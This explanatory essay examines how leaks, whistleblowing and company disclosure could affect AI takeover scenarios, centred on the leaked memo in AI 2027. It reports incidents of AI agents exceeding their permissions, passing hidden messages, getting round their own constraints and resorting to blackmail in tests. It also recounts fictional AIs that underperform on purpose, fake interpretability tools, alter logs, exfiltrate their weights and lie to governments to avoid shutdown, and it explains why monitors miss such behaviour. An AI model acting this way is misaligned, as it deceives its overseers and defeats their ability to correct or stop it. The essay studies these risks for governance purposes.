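# Leaks, whistleblowing and public disclosure in AI takeover scenarios

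## What counts as disclosure, and why insiders know more than the public

In AI governance, disclosure is any act that brings non-public information about an AI system or project to people outside it, whether through an official incident report or a leak. It matters most at frontier AI companies, the few firms that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, because these firms use their strongest models before anyone else can and largely decide what to publish. In some scenarios of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people can no longer take back, the course of events depends on a disclosure. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, a leaked memo about a misaligned model sets off a public outcry and brings the government into the company. Whether anything like that could happen depends on who would learn that a company's best AI was working against it, and what they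 would do.

"Working against it" here means misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers intended. Companies use the word more loosely. OpenAI applies it to any behavior inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI released six cases in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, a model correctly answered a question about lakes but had no source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. In another, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work, in order to "disregard its normal constraints." The takeover scenarios assume an AI that keeps a goal of its own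 from task to task and hides it from the people checking, which goes further than either case. An employee could have evidence of many incidents that fit OpenAI's definition and still have no evidence of an AI like that.

### The kinds of disclosure

In a leak, an employee gives an internal document to a reporter without authorization, usually on condition of anonymity. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, has documented 16 anonymous cases, which went through journalists, and 6 in which the insider gave a name. A report to a regulator is more formal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act lets a person complain about a breach to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces product rules. An open letter is a signed collective statement, such as the 2024 call for "a right to warn" by current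 and former staff of frontier AI companies. An insider can also resign publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that people in the industry had good reason to think AI could end humanity within the decade. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that several other former AI employees then spoke about their own departures.

Companies also disclose incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Other reports come from outside investigators to whom the company gives access. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote one in August 2026 about an attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

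Whistleblowing overlaps with these categories. It is an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger, and *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sorts such reports by whether they go to the employer, a government body, or anyone else, often the press. A warning to a manager is therefore whistleblowing but not yet disclosure, because the information has not left the organization. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it.

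The routes also convey different kinds of information. An open letter or a resignation mostly conveys a judgment that insiders are worried, and outsiders must decide how far to trust it. A leaked document provides evidence but little context, while a company's incident report provides plenty of context, selected by the company. ITPro notes that under OpenAI's framework any employee may flag a case and ask for publication, but technical staff decide. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Gulf News found no fixed timetable for complex cases, which would surely include a model with hidden goals of its own.

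Disclosures also differ in whether any harm has happened yet. Wei and Heim, who study systems for reporting AI incidents, treat the level of harm as one of seven dimensions on which such systems differ. The memo in the takeover scenarios concerns a future harm, which existing records cover poorly. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues observed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that the AI Incident Database then held more than 2,000 reports, all of tangible harms from deployed systems, and did not track anticipated risks or near misses.

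### What insiders know first

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets it. Frontier companies use their most advanced models this way for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Some writers reserve the term for models that only the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead include any model that does privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even when customers can buy the same model. Their definition seems right for this subject because a customer who chats with a model learns nothing about what a copy of it is doing to the training code of its successor.

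In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck guesses that access to one company's private information would help him about as much as knowing now what he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. His guess is close to the median view of the company staff he asked. But he is an unusually well-connected outsider who hears the industry's rumors and talks to its researchers, so the gap must be much wider for a legislator or a newspaper reader.

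Some past gaps were longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Buck thinks competition has since shortened such delays, and that employees' advantage now lies less in knowing about raw capability than in knowing which alignment problems come up, how the company deals with them, and how the training works in detail. Employees can also better see how colleagues react to signs of misalignment, which matters a lot for predicting what the company would do. No single employee sees everything, since companies practice some compartmentation, limiting people to the information their own tasks require. Buck estimates that a technical employee's knowledge is somewhat more than halfway between that of an outsider like him and that of the chief executive. He expects the gap between insiders and the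 public to grow again if one company's AIs speed up its research enough to give it a secure lead, because that company would then be under less pressure to release anything.

The interval in a 2026 case almost exactly matches Buck's. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, making their first successful edit on May 24. SiliconANGLE reports that addresses on OpenAI's own network began visiting the site on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. The public learned of the episode from Reuters in early September. According to the Reuters account in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it. The company said in explanation that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported.

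The law has begun to narrow the gap between what insiders and outsiders know, though more for governments than for the public. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all address risks from internal use, and SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. But Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose or make public.

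### Why the evidence is usually circumstantial

A worried insider would probably have a mixture of test results, monitoring alerts, findings from interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and memos in which colleagues argue about what the evidence means, and very little of this would be an explicit admission.

Test results, good or bad, are limited evidence of how a model will behave in real work. Anthropic has described tests in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript, but the situations were staged, so a skeptic can question whether the model would do the same in real work. Good results are no more reliable. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behavior, and that standard alignment tests recently failed to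 distinguish ordinary production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that short tests miss some behavior that appears only over long use, and that future models may learn to leave things out of the written reasoning that researchers inspect. In a 2026 statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI acknowledged that monitored internal use of a new model had revealed unwanted behavior that its deployment evaluations had not captured.

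Monitoring alerts are better evidence in one respect, because they come from real work, but they are also numerous and easy to produce. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a system that monitors customers' agents, cautions that a flag means only that somebody should review what the agent did, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

Interpretability findings are modest so far, and fall some way short of revealing a model's hidden plans. Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers identified a neural pattern they labeled "desperation" in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely in tests.

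People can agree on what a model did and still disagree about why. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, one Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and another attacked a real company's website. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. From the same transcripts, one reader can conclude that the test was botched and the software did as asked, while another can conclude that the system will attack real targets if it is wrongly told it is in a simulation.

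Internal memos are subject to the same uncertainty. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". An honest internal memo about a riskier model might well differ by only an adjective or two, and a newspaper could present it as reassuring or alarming.

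### From evidence to effect

For a disclosure to change anything, someone must see the evidence, judge it serious and reveal it. Other people must believe it and react in a way that puts pressure on decision-makers. Rivals then respond in one direction or another.

Even insiders already have difficulty seeing what AI systems do. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI work on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. An automated AI project, in which AI systems do most of the research, coding and monitoring, would leave even fewer people in a position to notice what the systems are doing.

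Someone then has to decide that the incident matters. OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki partly by saying that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", a matter for technical publications. Under its new framework, senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate a flagged case, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns also separates "potential misconduct" from "AI safety concerns". The distinction is real because an employee who suspects a model of deceiving its testers may have no human wrongdoing to report.

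LawAI argues in its case for whistleblower protections that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, but that fear of retaliation can keep them quiet. *Call on AI Companies*, which asks AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal channels. Executives fear that staff could release trade secrets under the name of whistleblowing, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* considers that fear justified. In a nationalized AI project, where a government runs or controls development and classifies the results, the secrets would belong to the state.

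Whether outsiders believe a claim depends on whether they can check it. Anthropic has published a risk report with passages redacted, showing the full text to its technical employees and promising it to some external reviewers. This is a reasonable way to protect dangerous details, but it leaves the public relying on the word of people who have read more. Pistillo and colleagues note that even the most extensive independent assessment so far of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was published with most of the decisive evidence redacted.

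Pressure from a disclosure works only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Executives and boards can pause a project themselves. A regulator needs technical competence, legal authority and independence, which Kolt and colleagues list among the requirements for a government body receiving safety reports. They describe that combination as a "muscle" that governments have yet to develop. An official who believes the memo but lacks the authority to order a halt can only ask for one.

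One company's disclosure can prompt its rivals to check their own systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic found its three incidents this way and urged other companies to look too. But Charnock and colleagues suggest that if a company reveals it has moved much of its computing power to internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own automated research.

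Three views of disclosure differ on whether this sequence runs to the end and what results if it does. On the hopeful view, it does, and the result is restraint, meaning that companies or governments slow, pause or place binding conditions on the development or use of the system. On the deflationary view, the sequence breaks early or midway because nobody sees the evidence, the public doesn't care, or the pressure fades before anyone with authority acts. On the third view, disclosure has large but harmful effects. Rivals learn how far ahead the leader is and start racing, speeding up or cutting safety work to compete, while the company that suffered the leak tightens compartmentation, so fewer people can see the next piece of evidence.

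## The leaked memo in AI 2027 and disclosure in other scenarios

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. In the story, the leak comes after nine months of tightening secrecy. Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander, a blogger, turned the team's forecasts into a narrative. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They intended *AI 2027* as a prediction, though they later added a note that 2027 was only the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their median dates were somewhat later. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it.

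### How the memo gets out

In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of the company's research. Only the immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies know everything the model can do. In February, China steals its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team.

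The measures that follow mainly target spies, but they also affect potential whistleblowers. In May OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense begins to require security clearances for anyone who works on its models. Most employees get one quickly, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers lose their roles or their jobs, the safety sympathizers out of "fear that they might whistleblow." By then the AIs do so much of the research that OpenBrain can spare these people fairly easily. In August the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external deployment, so the British government doesn't learn about models used only inside the company.

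The public knows that AI is advancing fast. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap model that outperforms its typical employee. The company is already unpopular, with 60% of people disapproving of it and 25% approving. But the public doesn't know about Agent-4, which arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in narrow areas, so Agent-4 comes to want research progress and treats the company's rules as an obstacle. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

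Agent-3, the older model that checks Agent-4's work, finds the first clue when it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and they get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was doing those tasks badly on purpose and the noise interfered with this. Interpretability probes, which are detectors trained on many examples of bad behavior, also keep picking up thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. This evidence isn't proof, because Agent-4 has to think about deception when it does alignment research, the probes give false alarms, and neural networks often produce odd test results. The researchers have also built deliberately misaligned models and found that the company's methods would not reliably detect or correct them, but that shows only that Agent-4 could be scheming unnoticed.

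The most worried researchers write an internal memo urging the company to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design something weaker and easier to understand. Colleagues answer that the alarms may be false, and that Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure datacenter with Agent-3 watching. The executives are interested, but DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is only two months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a footnote that Agent-4's scheming could very plausibly go undetected, in which case there would be no memo to leak.

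In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. AI 2027 covers the leak in one sentence. It doesn't identify the whistleblower or explain how the memo gets past the wiretaps and past Agent-4, which by now runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and watches its network for suspicious traffic. The gap is surprising because the story describes the theft of Agent-2 in a technical box, down to the number of servers and the size of the file fragments.

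### The reaction

The headline, "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns," is much more definite than the memo. Besides misalignment, the article describes evaluations that found extreme bioweapons capabilities, strong powers of persuasion and the ability to automate most white-collar jobs.

A huge backlash follows, helped along by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots that have been trying for years to turn Americans against AI. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. The tech industry and the intelligence agencies insist that there is an arms race and America must win it. In surveys, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments are furious to discover that the models they had been shown were obsolete. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits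 to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

People are angry about different things. Legislators who want to stop AI cite different concerns, including job losses, misalignment and dangerous capabilities, and many of them belong to the opposition party. The White House shares these concerns and also worries about OpenBrain's growing power. It was already nervous about the speed of progress before the memo came out. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest. Officials then tell the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has established oversight, although the committee has not yet decided anything.

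The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

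### Two endings from the same leak

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain amends the document that sets out how its models should behave and does some retraining with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. It becomes more careful, to avoid proving the worried researchers right, and continues designing Agent-5. Weaker models still flag some of its lies, and when people ask for an explanation, it tells them the research is too complicated for humans. The alignment team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones. AI 2027 describes no second leak.

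By November Agent-5 can identify the evidence that would make the committee stop, and it makes sure that none appears. For example, it builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Its leader fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own arguments about misalignment. Most Americans favor negotiations. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

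In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, which AI 2027 attributes to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. The committee doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicated, so they have to message each other in English that weaker models can read. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Only about ten people on the secret project had much experience in alignment, and AI 2027 estimates that the newcomers quintuple the project's expertise and reduce groupthink.

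The enlarged team then takes frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolates them and asks each the same questions about its past research. The copies all say that the work is too complicated to explain, an answer they can easily agree on without communicating. But they contradict one another when the researchers press for details. With the help of a new lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 had largely learned how to read the inner workings of AI models and was hiding this knowledge so that it could make the next system loyal to itself. These findings persuade OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

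OpenBrain continues its research during the slowdown and trains Safer-1, a model whose written reasoning people can follow. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can now see that it is. The American lead over China disappears. To protect what remains of the country's position, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. In December, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but agree on none of them.

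### What the leak changes

Before the leak in October, OpenBrain's executives could weigh the memo against the Chinese threat in private. Afterwards, government officials also have a vote, and members of Congress and allied leaders at least know there is something to ask about. It is hard to tell how much of this the leak causes, because the White House already distrusted OpenBrain and might have demanded a role in the decision within months anyway. But with research moving at 50 times the normal pace, a few months would have been far too late.

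The leak does not make the evidence stronger. The committee hears the same circumstantial case that the executives heard, and the same reply about DeepCent. Proof comes only in the slowdown ending, after the vote, because getting it requires locked memory, outside experts and isolated copies. If the committee had insisted on proof before slowing down, it would never have allowed the investigation that produced the proof, which is probably the most useful idea in the episode. In the race ending, the committee more or less does insist on proof, and the retraining then removes the clues.

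Public pressure alone can't explain why the endings differ, since the same newspaper story and backlash precede both votes. Two of the committee's ten members vote differently in the two endings. In the race ending, the public later supports talks with China, but the President refuses them. Even in the slowdown ending, where pressure works, it is imprecise. Some people want to shut AI down, others want to race faster, and the only law Congress passes in response sends payments to displaced workers.

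News of the danger doesn't restrain the rival either. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent learns what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem. It sees no way to slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for a quick fix that won't reduce performance much. The Chinese leadership chooses one that seems promising to everyone in the room, even though DeepCent has less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had in August.

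The Oversight Committee is another drawback of the leak, which may save people from an AI takeover by handing a great deal of power to perhaps twenty executives and officials. The committee's members gain control over the most powerful technology in the world, and some of the people in charge fantasize about using it to take over. A footnote in the race ending uses the writer C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners", meaning those who get to shape all later generations, for the victorious AIs. According to the same footnote, the Conditioners in the other ending are the Oversight Committee.

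### Criticism of the episode

The race ending of *AI 2027* was written first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. The slowdown ending was then written by asking what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. Anyone who cites the scenario as a forecast that a leak would bring restraint is therefore citing the ending its authors considered less likely. *AI 2027* states that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. It favors choosing to slow down over choosing to race, but does not endorse many of the other decisions in either branch.

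Max Harms thinks it is even less likely. Writing for himself in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the race ending the only realistic path of the two and says that the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles." He expects serious people to dismiss the Times story as exaggerated, OpenBrain's public relations department to offer a calmer version, and the rest of the news to move on. He thinks later alarms would be ambiguous enough for people in power to get used to ignoring them. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment seriously. He thinks that, because they are used to managing people, they would ask for better oversight when the problem called for a different kind of mind.

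This last objection is the most persuasive, because it fits the race ending well. An Oversight Committee is what such a leader would create, and he or she could easily be satisfied with it. Harms is less convincing when he takes the 20% figure to mean that the vast majority of people still don't take AI seriously. The survey asks for the single most important problem, so someone terrified of AI but more worried about the cost of living would not be counted. In the scenario, 20% is enough to put AI at the top of the list for the first time.

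Other critics argue that there would be less to leak. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* objects that AI companies have to sell their models to pay for research, so the public would have a better idea of what the technology could do. The scenario has them use 80 to 87% of their computing power for research and development in 2027, which the reviewer thinks no investor would fund on realistic revenues. He also calls the treatment of other countries "a Bay Area bubble view," because governments that knew they were uninformed would not wait to learn more from a newspaper. Harms agrees that companies would keep less secret, because they need to show off their models to attract talent and investors, and their employees and chief executives love to talk about success.

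These points apply more to the public's shock in October than to the memo itself. If a model as capable as Agent-4 were on sale, the Times could not reveal its existence, and people would already know how persuasive it was. Customers would still know nothing about the noise tests or about what copies of the model were doing to its successor inside the company. Having used the model might lead people to take the memo more seriously, or less seriously if they had used it for months without trouble.

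Inference Magazine's reviewer also finds the leaders in AI 2027 implausibly reckless. He argues that great powers fear anything that might upset nuclear deterrence, so no committee would be "jubilant" about a chance to defeat China, and he finds the scenario less frightening because its disasters depend on irresponsible decisions. If he is right, a leak would reach a more cautious government than AI 2027 depicts, and the slowdown would be easier to achieve than Harms thinks. Harms holds the opposite view, that AI 2027 makes officials too sane.

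A last problem is that Agent-4 lets people investigate it and switch it off in the slowdown ending. Harms points out that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down, so it would copy itself out of the datacenter in advance. Kokotajlo later accepted much the same criticism, writing that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" and that a real system would probably find some way to resist.

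### Disclosure in other scenarios

Kokotajlo made that admission in a comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another scenario from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. The new story, by Steven Veld, keeps the timeline and the leaked memo, but OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each about a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back.

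In the spring, before the leak, a NeuroMorph model updates the software that dispenses medication in a hospital network and removes a safety check to make it faster. Four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the logs that the model knew about the risk and did not tell the engineers. After protests in several states, Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for national security testing and authorizes $1.5 billion for research on interpretability and control. Veld believes that the deaths, together with rising unemployment, prepare people to react more strongly to the memo. A commenter on the story doubted this and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to shift opinion that much.

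When the memo reaches the New York Times on October 10, some people dismiss it as science fiction. The President orders an evaluation in which Agent-4 and Elara-3, Elaris's best model, examine each other. The Department of Energy oversees it, using complete memory banks and logs from both models. Over a week, the two models run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has already altered its own logs and points out anything that looks suspicious in Elara-3's record. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House nevertheless decides it can't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned," and orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy.

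Officials make better use of a leak here than in either ending of the original, because they respond to weak evidence by demanding more and then act before they are certain. Some of this improvement is assumed, since Veld says he made alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. Kokotajlo found the overall course of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but added that similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises he runs.

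The disclosure also comes too late. Agent-4 foresaw that OpenBrain might catch it, and by the time the memo leaks, it has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights and formed an alliance with DeepCent's model. Besides prompting restraint, the memo finally persuades NeuroMorph and Elaris to merge, partly because they are concerned about OpenBrain's safety practices and partly because they feel more urgency to beat OpenBrain.

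Publishing the test results has mixed effects too. The government releases a redacted report and gives the full version to the White House and selected congressional committees. Chinese experts read the public version with help from DeepCent's model, which is secretly on Agent-4's side and encourages them to doubt the report. Most come to suspect that the Americans called Agent-4 misaligned because it would not serve their ambitions. DeepCent still freezes its copies as a precaution, but the suspicion spreads to other countries.

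Agent-4 then posts its weights on public platforms and underground forums on November 5. It also writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, falsely claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. These governments have just learned from a leak that the Americans were hiding something, so they have some reason to listen to Agent-4 and no easy way to tell that it is lying. More than a dozen governments turn down American terms and start using it. The crisis ends in a settlement that leaves humanity in control of a quarter of outer space and the misaligned AIs in control of the rest.

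Harms imagines something similar in his own sketch. If a scandal about misalignment led to a shutdown, he expects that Agent-4 would campaign for recognition as a person and that countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia would be willing to host it. Otherwise disclosure matters little in his version. By August 2027 several AI agents have tried to escape their datacenters, fallen for traps and lied to their operators, and he expects only alignment researchers to care. The White House does begin to take over the industry, but in response to reports that China is ahead.

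The AI Futures Project's newest scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a forecast, so its events are weaker evidence of how governments would behave, though the group considers it plausible enough to aim for. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. In Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* in Astral Codex Ten, several "Mythos moments" convince the US government that events are out of control. The phrase presumably refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026. Analysts in the story still warn that if America slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage. The same argument wins the vote in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but here it leads the president to propose joint regulation to China, which accepts. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything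 but the model weights," which would let outside groups routinely check their work.

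## The case that disclosure brings restraint

Kokotajlo once opposed this much openness. He thought that announcing progress toward AGI would make rivals race harder, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to seize power. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay he kept in draft for a year and released after *AI 2027*. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces. If so, secrecy does little for safety, and it excludes most of the people who could notice a mistake.

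### The argument against secrecy

Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects company leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they will fear a public backlash, tougher competition and a government order to slow down. Automation makes secrecy easier, since a project with fewer staff has fewer people who might talk. A few dozen staff would be responsible for judging whether the AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss.

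Such a group would lack expertise and have trouble getting more, because every outside expert it consulted could leak. Its members would also have strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo said that competition leads people at AI companies to rationalize whatever keeps them in the race. He recalled telling colleagues in OpenAI's cafeteria that its training methods might produce a system that only pretended to be aligned. Some took this seriously, some had a plan for dealing with it, and others thought it was silly. He wished academics could have joined the argument.

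Mistakes might also be hard to correct later, because some alignment failures produce an AI that tries to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Kokotajlo expects hurried, automated research to produce at least a few of these failures. He thinks the most likely result of secrecy is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. If the AI does turn out to be aligned, those people gain enormous power over everyone else. He imagines leaders who would like to share that power but fear going on trial for their earlier recklessness, and who ask their AIs how to avoid a trial.

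The rest of the world would bear these risks without knowing that anyone was making a decision. Kokotajlo compares this to the secret Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued briefly and concluded that it was safe. He expects an AGI project to have arguments with similar stakes, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

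His essay is less encouraging about leaks. He predicts that company leaders will tell the president about the project early, partly as insurance against whistleblowers. A president who first hears about it from a whistleblower might shut it down, whereas one who is already involved will think "Traitor!" and can help discredit the story. By this reasoning, a leak is most useful before the White House joins the project, but in *AI 2027* it comes months afterwards.

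Kokotajlo would prefer routine openness. He wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, and companies and governments to adopt reporting rules that support that promise. For example, once a company's models reached a certain level, it would publish the scores of its best internal system. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it thinks its AI will not endanger the public, and let employees criticize it online without vetting their posts. These measures would let many more people point out what the company's few decision-makers had missed, though the same few would still make the decisions.

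### The proposal with Dean Ball

Some of these ideas also appear in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a proposal Kokotajlo published in Time with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was then at the Mercatus Center and later advised the White House on AI. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, a California AI bill of which Ball was a prominent critic. Their proposal came out a few weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

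They proposed that a company tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their safety cases, with redactions where necessary. The safety cases would not need government approval. The law would protect whistleblowers, with the last draft of SB 1047 as a starting point. Governments could require these measures, or companies could adopt them voluntarily.

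Ball and Kokotajlo shared concerns that help explain their agreement. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he had started writing about AI because he feared centralized control of it, and that he defended open-source models for the same reason. Kokotajlo had the same fear and had recently become more supportive of open source. Both also thought that keeping the public uninformed might lead to harmful laws, or to no law when one was needed.

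Ball and Kokotajlo hoped transparency would lead to different things. Ball believes rules often worsen the problem they address. He wanted companies largely to govern themselves for the next couple of years, while better information improved everyone's incentives. Kokotajlo wanted regulation that would take decisions about frontier AI away from companies, and he thought an informed public would produce more competent regulation.

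They also disagreed about whether developers could solve alignment by fixing problems as they appeared. Ball suspected they could, while Kokotajlo thought a single mistake around the level of AGI could be fatal. But Ball admitted that he didn't know, and that companies had an incentive to share his assumption whether or not it was true. He considered OpenAI fairly responsible, but didn't think his hunch about its culture should settle policy. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, because people don't have to be alarmed already to accept it.

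The proposal offers less protection to someone who gives a memo to a newspaper. Ball worried about exposing companies' intellectual property, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that legal protection should not extend to publishing such material. An employee whose evidence included trade secrets would instead take it privately to a government body.

### Four mechanisms and what each requires

Disclosure could bring restraint in four ways, each under different conditions. Outside experts could check the evidence, legislators and regulators could gain grounds to act, rivals could learn that the danger threatens them too, and managers could behave better because they expect exposure.

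Kokotajlo gives an example of a decision that outside experts could improve. A company catches its AI being dishonest in certain cases, penalizes those cases in training and continues once it detects no more. The training may have made the AI honest or taught it to hide its dishonesty better. Kokotajlo estimates that his transparency measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into questions like this. There is some evidence that outsiders notice problems. Before it disbanded, OpenAI's Superalignment team published a brief sketch of how it might align AGI, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, remembered that the team's best results came from making the stronger model more willing to overrule the weaker one. He found this worrying because humans would be the weaker supervisor.

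Outside checking works only if outsiders have enough material to reach their own conclusions. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes an independent analysis of OpenAI's published biological-risk tests for o1-preview. The analyst could not tell from the tests whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk," and doubted that OpenAI could either. Scientists reading the leaked memo in *AI 2027* would be in a similar position, since they could debate its claims but not rerun the noise test. They would also need time and somebody in charge who was willing to listen.

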